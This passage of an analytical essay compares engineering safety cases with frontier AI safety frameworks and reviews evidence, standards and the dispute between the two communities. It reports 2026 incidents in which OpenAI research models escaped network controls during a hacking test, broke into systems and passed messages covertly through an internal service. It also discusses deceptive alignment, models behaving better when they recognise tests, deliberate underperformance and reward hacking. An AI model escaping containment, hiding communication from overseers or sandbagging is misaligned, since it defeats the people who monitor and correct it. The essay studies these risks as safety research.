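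This is a better reply than urging engineers in general terms to be critical, because an assessor can see which doubts the developers considered and add others. It does not remove the bias altogether, because developers who are confident in their system may record only the objections they can answer. The search works best when somebody with no stake in the project takes part. UL 4600's prompts also help, by showing developers hazards that other people thought of. AMLAS asks for an "adversarial mindset" in gathering verification data, but its template arguments mostly begin with the claim that something is sufficient, which leaves them more open to Leveson's charge.

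Assurance 2.0 also comes from people with an interest in safety cases. Bloomfield co-founded Adelard, the company behind a commercial tool for writing them.

### Evidence that the methods work

Each school can explain why its method should find more problems, but showing that it does is harder because accidents are rare and no company builds the same aircraft twice to compare two methods. In *The State of Practice in System Safety Research Evaluation* (2010), Andrew Rae and two colleagues at York concluded that researchers seldom rigorously evaluate the methods they propose.

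Much of the evidence about safety cases is practitioners' opinions of them. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) invited 45 people they knew or had met at safety conferences to be interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, and nine agreed. The nine had between six and 25 years of experience and included two assessors from an American federal agency. The researchers interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes, then asked them to rate the importance of the benefits and difficulties they had described from 1 to 5.

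| Benefit of safety cases | People who mentioned it | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| Helps developers and assessors communicate | 7 | 3.86 |
| Makes developers think more rigorously about safety | 3 | 3.86 |
| Provides an argument where no rules exist yet | 2 | 3.71 |
| Easy to engage with, because it uses diagrams | 4 | 3.14 |

These averages are possible with seven answers but not with eight or nine, so two people probably did not complete the ratings. The third benefit matters most for learned systems, but only two participants raised it.

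Participants also described seven kinds of difficulty. They considered the size of safety cases the most important, followed by the work of updating them whenever the software changes. The risk that manufacturers overlook hazards through confirmation bias or conflicts of interest came sixth. That ranking is weak evidence against Leveson, because people are poor judges of their own biases and these participants already worked with safety cases. The study helps explain why engineers like the method and what frustrates them, but it cannot show whether their systems became safer.

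Other researchers have tried to calculate how confident people should be in a safety case. They assign a number to each piece of evidence and combine the numbers to get one for the main claim. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed 12 such techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). The inventors had usually supported their techniques with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples and found that the techniques could give implausible answers. They advised against relying on any of these techniques to approve critical systems until someone had validated it.

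Their finding is relevant to a disagreement that Troubitsyna and colleagues recorded at the German seminar. Some researchers treat a safety case as a model that a computer can evaluate, which would help developers who release new software every few weeks. Others see it mainly as a way for people to explain their reasoning to one another. The evidence so far favours the second view, since Cheng's participants valued communication highly and there is little trust in the calculations. Keysight and York will face the same problem if they try to reduce the safety of a learned component to a score.

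Leveson's method, STPA, has some experimental support. Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner, then at the University of Stuttgart, had 21 students apply STPA and two older techniques to a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system (*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software*, 2015). The students identified a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but needed more time. This is better evidence than an opinion survey because it compares methods on the same task. But the students were beginners, and a wider range of requirements is useful only if it includes the ones that would prevent an accident.

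A similar experiment could test the charge of confirmation bias. Researchers could plant flaws in a design, ask some teams to argue that it is safe and others to attack it, and count the flaws each team finds. They would need realistic safety cases, but Cheng's participants complained that companies rarely share real examples because the material is too sensitive. The Swedish team's published case is one exception. Another may come from the UL 4600 committee, which met in April 2026 to discuss adding an example safety case to the standard, according to a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission.

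## The dispute over safety cases for frontier AI

Engineers had been writing safety cases for decades when AI developers began to adopt them in 2024, but there was little experimental evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Several engineers who had worked on them for much of their careers objected to how AI developers adapted the idea. The dispute is partly about how to keep a powerful model from doing harm and partly about whose methods should be called "safety".

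### Two communities with one name

*A tale of two research communities* (2020) is a University of York blog post by Francis Rhys Ward, who had worked in York's programme on autonomous systems and was about to start a doctorate at Imperial College London. Ward described two groups that both said they worked on AI safety. Safety engineers set requirements for a particular machine, such as a robot that works beside people in a factory, and gathered evidence that it met them. McDermid and colleagues date safety engineering to about 1950, when space flight and some military projects created new dangers. The other group was much newer and worried about machines more intelligent than people, and about how to give them the same goals as their makers.

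Ward illustrated this worry with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. A safety engineer would normally fit an emergency stop and check that the circuit works, but the younger group wanted to know whether the robot would stop people from reaching the button.

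The two groups also used the same words differently. Ward reproduced a scheme in which DeepMind's safety researchers divided their problems into specification, robustness and assurance. The researchers used "assurance" to mean monitoring and controlling a system in operation, whereas engineers use it to mean justified confidence in the system, most of which must exist before operation begins.

In a 2024 study of how the younger community produces knowledge, Ahmed and colleagues examined its web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. They argued that these activities build the community and its body of ideas at the same time. A researcher there can become influential through a forum post or a preprint that other members find convincing, without waiting for a journal or a committee.

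AI developers and the researchers around them review their work on safety cases informally, which lets them work quickly. Feakins and colleagues list 13 documents on safety cases from this community, and say that none of the work they cite on the subject has gone through formal peer review, probably because the field moves so quickly. But the community can easily miss a mistake about another field, because few of its readers know that field.

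### How the idea reached AI developers

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, appeared in March 2024. They suggested four kinds of argument that a developer could use, and expected the choice to change as models became more capable:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the measures around the model would prevent one.
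- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but would not.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed using safety cases in both company self-regulation and government regulation. They acknowledged that it was still unclear what a safety case for a frontier model would look like.

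The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases one of its research programmes in the same year. Its staff and outside researchers then sketched possible cases, including a template for arguing that a model cannot help attackers much with hacking. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, took its definition of a safety case from the Clymer and Buhl papers. The idea went from a preprint to an international report in ten months, while ISO/IEC's guidance on AI in safety functions took almost four years.

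Both papers justified the proposal by pointing to older industries. Clymer and co-authors noted that six British industries used safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues mentioned aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this reasoning works only if developers also adopt the methods that made safety cases useful in those industries. They are right, since a developer that adopts only the name cannot cite those industries' record as evidence for its own safety case. That record also rests largely on practitioners' opinions.

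Google DeepMind's first framework borrowed the idea of a safety case but used it differently. It set out four levels of protection for deployed models, numbered 0 to 3. At level 2, the company would make a safety case that incidents would stay below a prescribed number. This puzzled McDermid and colleagues, because the framework concerned dangers such as biological weapons, where any number above zero seems too high. They suggested a more sensible reading, in which an "incident" is any occasion when a safeguard has to act. Several safeguards would then have to fail together before anyone was harmed, and the company could learn from cases in which only one failed.

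### The steps that AI frameworks left out

In November 2024 the UK institute held a conference in Berkeley on developers' safety frameworks. Bloomfield and Rushby contributed a paper on how engineers assure a critical system. They divided the work into eight steps and found that even the AI proposal closest to their own approach covered only three. That proposal, "guaranteed safe" AI, came from David Dalrymple and colleagues, who want a mathematical guarantee that a system's behaviour satisfies a formal safety specification.

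| Step | Example for an autopilot | In "guaranteed safe" AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Aircraft, weather, sensors and the ways they fail | Yes |
| 2. State what the system must do | Hold altitude within a certain range | No |
| 3. Analyse hazards | The nose pitches down without a command | No |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | Yes |
| 5. Validate the requirements | Check that they deal with every hazard, including any that a remedy creates | No |
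| 6. Specify how the system works | How the software will use each sensor reading | No |
| 7. Build and verify it | Review, analyse and test the code | Yes |
| 8. Make the assurance case | Argue that the earlier steps justify putting the aircraft into service | No |

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some of the missing steps may be implicit. But they consider steps 3, 5 and 8 the most important and the most prone to failure, and the proposal mentions none of them.

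Bloomfield and Rushby were harsher about the frameworks that companies and governments had published. None of those they examined described how to turn hazards into explicit requirements, or how to surround a weak component with others that compensate for it. Developers relied on red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, and then adjusted the model to correct them. Bloomfield and Rushby likened this to asking a fox to guard a henhouse. They preferred a guard, a simpler and separately assured component that checks the model's actions and can block them.

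Practice has since moved towards their advice. OpenAI now relies on four layers of protection, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). It trains models to behave as intended, restricts the files and networks they can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors behaviour so that staff can intervene. If one layer fails, the others should limit the damage. OpenAI also says it cannot yet rely on training alone to prevent harm, which is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby argued. These layers don't replace hazard analysis, because somebody still has to work out what each one must stop.

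### Dangers that arise before release

The most important complaint from Feakins and colleagues is about timing. Clymer and co-authors wrote mainly about the decision to deploy a model, although they said others could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues think this focus leads a developer to argue that a finished model is safe because nobody found anything wrong with it. Aviation engineers would not accept such an argument. They test what a bird strike does to a propeller, but they trust the aircraft mainly because of choices its designers made over years of development.

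One such choice for a language model is what to leave out of the training data. A developer who removes material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons before training has less of this dangerous knowledge to suppress afterwards. If the developer starts the safety case only after training, it can document this choice but comes too late to influence it.

Events at OpenAI in July 2026 strongly supported this complaint. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for managing software components. The models also reached the internet through this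 service. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a safety case confined to release decisions would not have covered it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" capability threshold, whatever the plans for its release. But developers find out whether a model has reached a threshold by testing it, so safeguards that depend on the result come too late if the model escapes during the test, as these models did.

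OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, was similarly limited. It applied to models the company had deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so it did not clearly cover a research model under test.

In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. In a second incident, on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline exploited a misconfigured part of the network to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job.

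OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that such cases could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

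By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The paper attributes the stricter requirements to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI, at least, has therefore accepted the engineers' point about timing, though it seems to have done so more because of the incident than because of a paper.

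One of the new safeguards, similar to those in chemical plants, is a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function into a program. If the central system becomes unavailable, the frontier models also stop. Engineers can test this function and state how reliable it is without understanding how the model thinks, but it helps only if somebody notices the trouble and gives the order.

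Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing a safety case by stage. *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the UK institute, discusses a separate case for the first phase of training. The critics fear that reviewers will lose sight of how the stages affect one another. This objection is weaker, because functional-safety assessors also examine projects in phases, and OpenAI's July incident suggests that a review before each phase is useful. But reviewers need to carry evidence forward, so that whoever approves a release knows what went wrong in training.

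Their other criticism of Hilton and colleagues' paper is more convincing. They read it as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for low-capability models. Uber's test programme and the Nimrod safety case both failed largely because of how organisations behaved, and more capable technology would not have prevented either failure.

### A worked example: deceptive alignment

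A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want during training and testing because this helps it pursue different goals later. Feakins and colleagues use this possibility to show how an engineer would build a safety case for a frontier model.

The paper begins with an ISO/IEC guide that separates hazards from hazardous events and treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It calls deceptive alignment a hazardous event in one place and a hazard in another, even though it tells AI researchers to define hazards clearly. "Hazard" seems the better word, since deceptive alignment is a condition a model may be in. The event would be something the model did, such as sabotaging the software that monitors it. The distinction matters because engineers can sometimes prevent the event even if they cannot tell whether the hazard is present.

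The developers then try to eliminate the hazard. If they can't, they make harm less likely or less severe, for example by changing the training or limiting who can use the model. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI models. The researchers trained models to reason about written safety rules before acting, and reported that scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%. A named "risk owner" must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, called residual risk, or pay for more protection.

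Finally, the developers set out the argument in goal structuring notation (GSN), a kind of diagram in which boxes hold claims and the evidence for them. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. The argument in the paper has four levels:

1. The main claim is that the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact.
2. To support it, the developers examine each dangerous possibility they have identified. The example has two, deceptive alignment and help with CBRN weapons.
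3. For each possibility, they argue separately about the controls they applied in development, at deployment and after deployment.
4. They attach evidence to each of these claims, drawing on published research such as the experiment on scheming and an automated tool from Anthropic for auditing models.

The third level is the main improvement on a case written only for release. A developer who did nothing about deception during training will have an empty branch that a reviewer can see. GSN has a symbol for claims not yet supported.

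The evidence is much weaker than the structure. If the tests resembled the situations a model will encounter, a failure rate just under 1% would fall within the numerical band for SIL 2. But an emergency shutdown system at that level may be needed only once a year. If a widely used model encountered 10,000 situations a day in which deception would serve its goals, the same failure rate would mean it deceived someone about 100 times a day.

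The last decision, whether to accept the residual risk, is also harder than in older industries. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of human extinction looks infinite, even when its probability is negligible. They recommend a British principle under which companies must reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. But no finite cost is out of proportion to an infinite loss, so the principle would forbid every release unless somebody first put a limit on the loss or chose a tolerable probability. A regulator can overrule a chemical plant's operator on such questions, whereas the developer of a frontier model would usually own the risk and accept it on behalf of people who had no say.

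### When a model recognises the test

Alignment researchers can reply that the engineers' methods depend on tests that resemble real use. The formula for failure-free testing includes this assumption, which is usually reasonable because a pedestrian detector, for example, does not behave better when somebody is assessing it. But a language model that can distinguish tests from real use might behave better in tests, so a perfect record in a thousand of them may not show how it behaves in real use.

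The experiment in the worked example illustrates the problem. Bronson Schoen and colleagues also found that models often recognised that their alignment was being tested, and took fewer covert actions when they did. They could not rule out that this recognition explained part of the improvement. The rate of covert actions in ordinary use may therefore be higher than the figure of under 1%, by an unknown amount.

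How much a pass should reassure reviewers depends on how often a deceptive model would fail the same tests. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptively aligned, and that an honest model would pass their tests 99% of the time. If a deceptive model would fail 90% of the time, a pass reduces their estimate to about 1%. If a deceptive model recognises most tests and fails only 10% of the time, a pass reduces it to about 9%. Repeating the same tests adds little, since a model that recognised them once will probably recognise them again.

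Engineers can express this objection using Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, in which reviewers ask whether each piece of evidence would also fit the opposite claim. A passed test fits "this model is deceptive and recognised the test" almost as well as "this model is honest", so under their rules it should count for very little. They already say that red teaming and other external tests give very low confidence in a trained model.

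Neither group has a test that removes the doubt. OpenAI assesses how easy each model is to monitor, since cheating is easier to catch when the plan appears in the model's written reasoning. McDermid and colleagues also see promise in this approach, because OpenAI's testers found new kinds of cheating by reading the o1 model's reasoning. Written reasoning is useful evidence as long as it reflects what the model is doing. The guards that the engineers prefer are sounder in principle, because they can block a dangerous action regardless of why the model attempts it, but somebody must specify in advance which actions are dangerous.

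### A model without a fixed environment

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that developers of general-purpose models cannot simply copy their method. Its first five steps are difficult for such a model because the developer does not know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to run a warehouse.

Aviation avoids the problem by certifying only whole products. The FAA approves aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a function in a particular aircraft. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it must be gentle with frail people who move unpredictably, while in a factory the main precaution may be to disable it before maintenance staff come near. They call assessing a product in its setting "downstream" safety, and frontier developers' work on the model itself "upstream" safety.

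The car industry has a precedent for upstream safety analysis in ISO 26262, which lets a supplier analyse a component without knowing which car it will go into. McDermid and colleagues say from experience that this is hard even for an electric motor, because a car might have one on each wheel, one on the rear axle or some other arrangement, and the supplier must analyse them all. A frontier model has vastly more possible uses.

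AI developers have responded by looking for the worst things a model could do anywhere. Google DeepMind's first framework named four areas of concern:

- acquiring resources to run more copies of itself;
- helping people to develop biological threats;
- automating cyberattacks;
- speeding up AI research.

Safety engineers would not call these hazards, because whether they cause harm depends on how they are used. An AI that acquires computing power might use it to draw cats or to look for signs of cancer. McDermid and colleagues compare the four with what aviation engineers call particular risks, such as an engine that bursts and cuts fuel, power and hydraulic lines at once. They add that faster AI research could be a common cause of the other three.

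Planning for the worst case is respectable engineering. Nuclear designers, for example, choose the largest credible tsunami or projectile, justify that choice, and show that the plant can withstand it. Bloomfield and Rushby find that AI frameworks lack this justification. In the international commitments they made in Seoul in 2024, companies concentrated on extreme misuse without explaining how those dangers had been selected. Bloomfield and Rushby worry more about fairly good AI that people use everywhere, because a minor fault can become intolerable when millions of people encounter it. Such AI could put people out of work or spread mediocre information without anyone intending harm.

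The threshold in Clymer and co-authors' paper has the same effect. They define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Aviation classes a failure that destroys one full airliner as catastrophic, but such a failure could fall below this threshold. A paper can limit its scope this way, but a developer that adopts the same limit needs someone else to look for smaller disasters and cannot assume that its customers will do so.

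The two kinds of work could support each other if model developers gave their customers reliable general information. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through representative applications in detail to find out which claims about a model would help the people who build products with it. A customer who makes a tool for hospital pharmacists might want to know how often the model misreads a dose, and whether it makes the same mistake each time. The developer could measure this without knowing the hospital, but the customer would still have to find out what happens to a patient when the dose is wrong.

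### Greenblatt's case for risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to safety cases from inside the younger community. In a 2025 essay, *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he proposes that companies publish their honest view of how much risk their models pose, and why. He thinks writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects", meaning it makes people worse at judging what is true.

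The worry resembles Nancy Leveson's, that engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to believe it is. Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt has rediscovered an old debate and his criticism applies to the developers' version of safety cases. In their view, a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, which is what Greenblatt wants companies to do.

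Their answer addresses only part of his objection. Starting earlier would produce more evidence, some of which might be unwelcome. But the safety case must still end with the conclusion that the system is safe enough, and the people writing it still work for a company that wants to release the system. BAE Systems worked on the Nimrod safety case for about four years and missed the fire risk, so a long process does not prevent mistakes when the people doing the work assume the system is safe.

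Greenblatt's proposal also suits the present state of knowledge better. OpenAI regards a rigorous safety case as a goal, which implies that it cannot yet write one for its most capable models. If a law demanded one before every release, a company in that position would have to stop releasing models or overstate its confidence. In a risk report, it could estimate a 2% chance of a serious accident and explain what it did not know.

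The drawback of a risk report is that a company could publish a risk estimate of 2%, receive some criticism and release the model anyway. A safety case has to meet a standard set beforehand, so a regulator or a board has grounds to refuse the release if the case falls short. Few governments have set such a standard for frontier models, which removes much of that advantage. Companies could begin with risk reports and move to safety cases once someone outside the companies has decided how much risk is tolerable.

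### Which criticisms defend territory

Developers who followed the engineers' advice on timing, choice of hazards and weak tests would build or release models differently. Accepting some of the other complaints from Feakins and colleagues would mainly change who counts as competent.

They say, for instance, that the idea of a "national security safety case", which came from a researcher at Apollo Research, would surprise safety engineers, because safety and security have historically been separate fields. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have at least as strong a claim to speak for safety engineering, recommend combining the two and quote a British government slogan, "if it's not secure it's not safe". The separation is a habit of some parts of the profession, and it would be a poor guide for a technology that users may try to turn into a weapon or that may break into other computers by itself.

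The complaint about "risk cases" is similar. Clymer and co-authors suggest that reviewers read a risk case, which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventor, Haddon-Cave, meant them to replace safety cases. But Haddon-Cave's Risk Case was a shorter, more candid kind of safety case, not an argument that a system is dangerous. The proposal from Clymer and co-authors is a good one with a confusing name. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend much the same thing under the name "counter-case".

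Their criticism of notation is partly about substance. In the UK institute's template on hacking, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument between them. Feakins and colleagues call this a mistake, but GSN allows it, and they do the same in their own example. The real weakness is that the claim goes well beyond the evidence. Testers can observe that a model failed to invent a new attack in their trials, but to conclude that it poses no such risk, they need a reason to think that nobody with more time or better tools would succeed. Adding an argument box would help only if the developer used it to give that reason.

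They also reject a proposal by Clymer and co-authors to turn parts of safety cases into "hard standards", because they think a safety case should stay flexible. Yet they recommend industry standards for frontier AI modelled on SILs, and Habli helped create York's template arguments for learned components. Engineers have long combined flexible arguments with fixed rules, and the developers could reasonably do the same.

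AI developers also draw boundaries, often by choosing whom to consult. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names the outside organisations that the company has invited to examine its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four specialise in testing or interpreting AI models, and none is a functional-safety assessor.

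## Whether the division helps or hinders the scrutiny of new risks

Safety engineers and AI researchers could work separately without much harm if each group soon learned what the other had found. Publication dates roughly show how long that takes, and trials of the engineers' methods on AI products suggest what developers miss by not using them.

### How long four risks took to reach safety standards

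Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

Learned systems also do worse when operating conditions differ from the training data. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed this for image recognition in 2011 by training models on one collection of photographs and testing them on others.

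An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues changed photographs in ways people could not see, and a neural network then classified a school bus as an ostrich.

The newest of the four problems is a model that behaves differently when tested. In December 2024 Apollo Research reported that some language models deliberately did badly on arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities.

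| Risk | Early demonstration | First functional-safety document to discuss it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 1998 | TR 5469, January 2024 | About 25 years |
| Shift between training and operating conditions | 2011 | TR 5469, January 2024 | About 12 years |
| Adversarial examples | December 2013 | TR 5469, January 2024 | 10 years |
| Different behaviour under test | December 2024 | None known by December 2026 | 2 years so far |

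The delays would be shorter under a broader definition of a safety standard. Ullrich and colleagues list an ISO/IEC overview of trustworthy AI from 2020 and a report on the robustness of neural networks from 2021. UL 4600 covered machine learning in driverless cars from April 2020. Even if those documents count, the delay for adversarial examples was more than six years. The blank in the last row is also uncertain, because a draft standard may mention the problem. Ullrich and colleagues counted 102 standards in preparation in 2024 that bear on AI in automated driving.

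The table shows that published warnings took a decade or more to reach the documents functional-safety engineers work from. Committee members may have known about the warnings before then, since TR 5469 alone took almost four years to produce. The table also does not show that the delay hurt anyone. In 1998 hardly anyone proposed letting a trial-and-error learner control dangerous machinery, so a committee had little reason to address a warning based on a simulated bicycle.

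Earlier requirements might not have achieved much either. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that researchers had still not raised accuracy much above 70% on a well-established test of resistance to adversarial examples. A standards committee that demanded such resistance in 2015 would have had no reliable method to recommend, although it could have warned engineers not to depend on a camera alone.

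In another respect the dates are too generous, because TR 5469 contains no requirements.

Rule-makers can move faster than standards bodies. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for testing methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers. Independent experts finished the code in July 2025, seven months after Apollo's report, without needing votes from national standards bodies. But the code lets developers choose the method, whereas a standard would have to be precise enough for an assessor to check compliance.

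### What engineers' methods find in AI products

Researchers have tried two of the engineers' methods on AI. In Leveson's STPA, analysts look for dangerous commands in a diagram of who controls what. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s, analysts list each function of a product or step of a process, ask how it could fail, and score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to get a priority number, which they use to decide what to fix first.

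In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people at six technology companies what they thought of both methods. The participants studied or managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as discrimination, and most worked for large multinationals. They strongly agreed that the methods would bring structure to work that was then inconsistent across projects.

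Participants were much less sure that their employers would adopt the methods. Companies rewarded product teams for launches, and some made ethical review optional. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person. Participants also asked how either method would work for a language model with many uses or no particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby see the same difficulty with frontier models.

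Participants gave their first impressions of each method after the interviewer had explained it for about five minutes, using a car tyre and a new surgical technique as examples. None of them was an expert in safety engineering. The interviews took place in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and companies may have changed since.

The following year, some of the same researchers tried the methods themselves on software that generates images from written descriptions (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023, *Beyond the ML Model*). They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models. They then applied both methods to preparing the training data, building the model into a product, and an artist's use of that product. They identified 47 possible failures with FMEA and 47 potentially unsafe commands with STPA. Some overlapped, and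 the researchers summarise the result as more than 50 hazards and failures.

For example, a filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use, so the software could not draw what artists from those groups described. STPA also identified problems between teams that testing the model alone would not reveal. The team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them, or the product team might never see the results of the filter that checks finished images.

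The six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours each, or less than two working weeks in all, not counting the interviews and workshops. They required no details of how the model worked internally.

It is harder to say whether the hazards were new. Rismani and colleagues compared them with published research and news coverage, and found several that nobody seemed to have discussed. But companies rarely publish their internal problems, so the developers may have known about late requirements for years. The researchers, several of whom worked at Google, did not check their results against any developer's own list of hazards. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they present the work as an illustration rather than a complete analysis.

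*From Silos to Systems* (2024) concludes from three real cases that STPA applies readily to AI systems, and turns STPA into a guideline called PHASE, which the researchers tried out with graduate students. These results suggest that people can learn the method but, like the earlier work, don't show that it finds hazards the developers had missed.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that frontier developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius then applied STPA to a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company and concluded that the method can identify causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. Because the deployment was hypothetical, Mylius could not check with its developer whether those causes were already known.

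The nearest thing to a real test is a pilot at Google that Mylius cites, though it concerned the reliability of online services, not AI. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in those services. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents that Google had suffered. The engineers may have benefited from hindsight.

Together the trials make a good case that AI developers should use these methods, because they cost little and direct attention to areas that model testing does not cover. The trials don't yet show how many hazards developers are missing. A company could find out by listing every hazard it knows of before the analysts start, then comparing that list with theirs.

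### What the National Academies committee found

The National Academies advise the US government and public on science and engineering. Their study covers machine learning in physical systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids, as of the end of 2024. Its main finding was that the machine-learning and safety-engineering communities have "different methods, standards, and cultures" that they must reconcile.

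According to the committee, machine-learning researchers concentrate on a component's benchmark performance and seldom write formal specifications, model the whole system or carry out a failure mode and effects analysis. Safety engineers expect to be able to explain and trace a component's behaviour, and machine-learning researchers are still trying to make this possible. The committee found "minimal interaction" between the two groups, and complained that machine-learning researchers seemed ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks.

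"Minimal" seems too strong a word for standards bodies, because the committee itself describes the joint group of AI and functional-safety experts that is drafting TS 22440. The word may be more accurate for universities and scientific conferences, where the committee wanted far more contact.

The committee illustrated the divide by contrasting the 97% accuracy of the best image classifier it cited, measured on a standard benchmark, with the 10⁻⁹ error rate that safety engineers expect. George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the committee, repeats the contrast in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*.

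The first number is a share of images, while the second is usually an hourly rate, so they don't show how large the gap is. A camera system that classified ten images a second with 97% accuracy would make about 1,080 mistakes an hour. Most would do no harm, because a car can tolerate a wrong label on a single frame. The committee's practical conclusion does not depend on the size of the gap. Engineers have to build safe systems from learned parts that will sometimes be wrong, for example by adding radar or lidar to a camera.

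For this the committee wants models that can report how uncertain they are and recognise inputs outside their competence. It admits that neither ability will be perfect. For example, a driver-assistance system that is safe only in clear weather might use a camera to check for fog. If it learned to recognise fog from examples, it will sometimes miss fog and keep driving.

The committee's proposals on institutions go further than its technical ones:

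- Manufacturers should show that a system is safe enough before broad use, so that safety does not depend on investigations after accidents.
- Boards like those that approve medical research on human subjects should review plans to deploy machine learning in safety-critical systems.
- Companies should report crashes and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body, which would publish its analyses.
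- Universities should teach systems safety to people who study machine learning.

The study does not cover the other dispute in AI safety. The committee did not examine chatbots, and it put broader "AI safety" concerns outside its scope while saying that they deserve urgent attention. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on those concerns, supported the study. The committee proposed a plan to bring together the engineers who certify aircraft and the researchers who train image classifiers, but said little about general-purpose models beyond warning that their performance falls short of safety standards.

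### Lessons from older disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers are repeating other industries' mistakes. They review research on disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and conclude that people usually knew about the danger beforehand but their organisations failed to act on it. The title alludes to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on American carmakers, and AUC (area under the curve) is a common score for how well a model tells two categories apart.

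| Lesson | Example from the past | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger flew in colder weather than its seals could stand | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives work against safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | The submarine USS Scorpion sank after a shortened overhaul | Companies ship trial versions that others come to depend on |
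| Managers discourage bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a stress test gave a worrying result | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe parts can make an unsafe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and guard models |
| Designers pass responsibility to users | Uber's test driver | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

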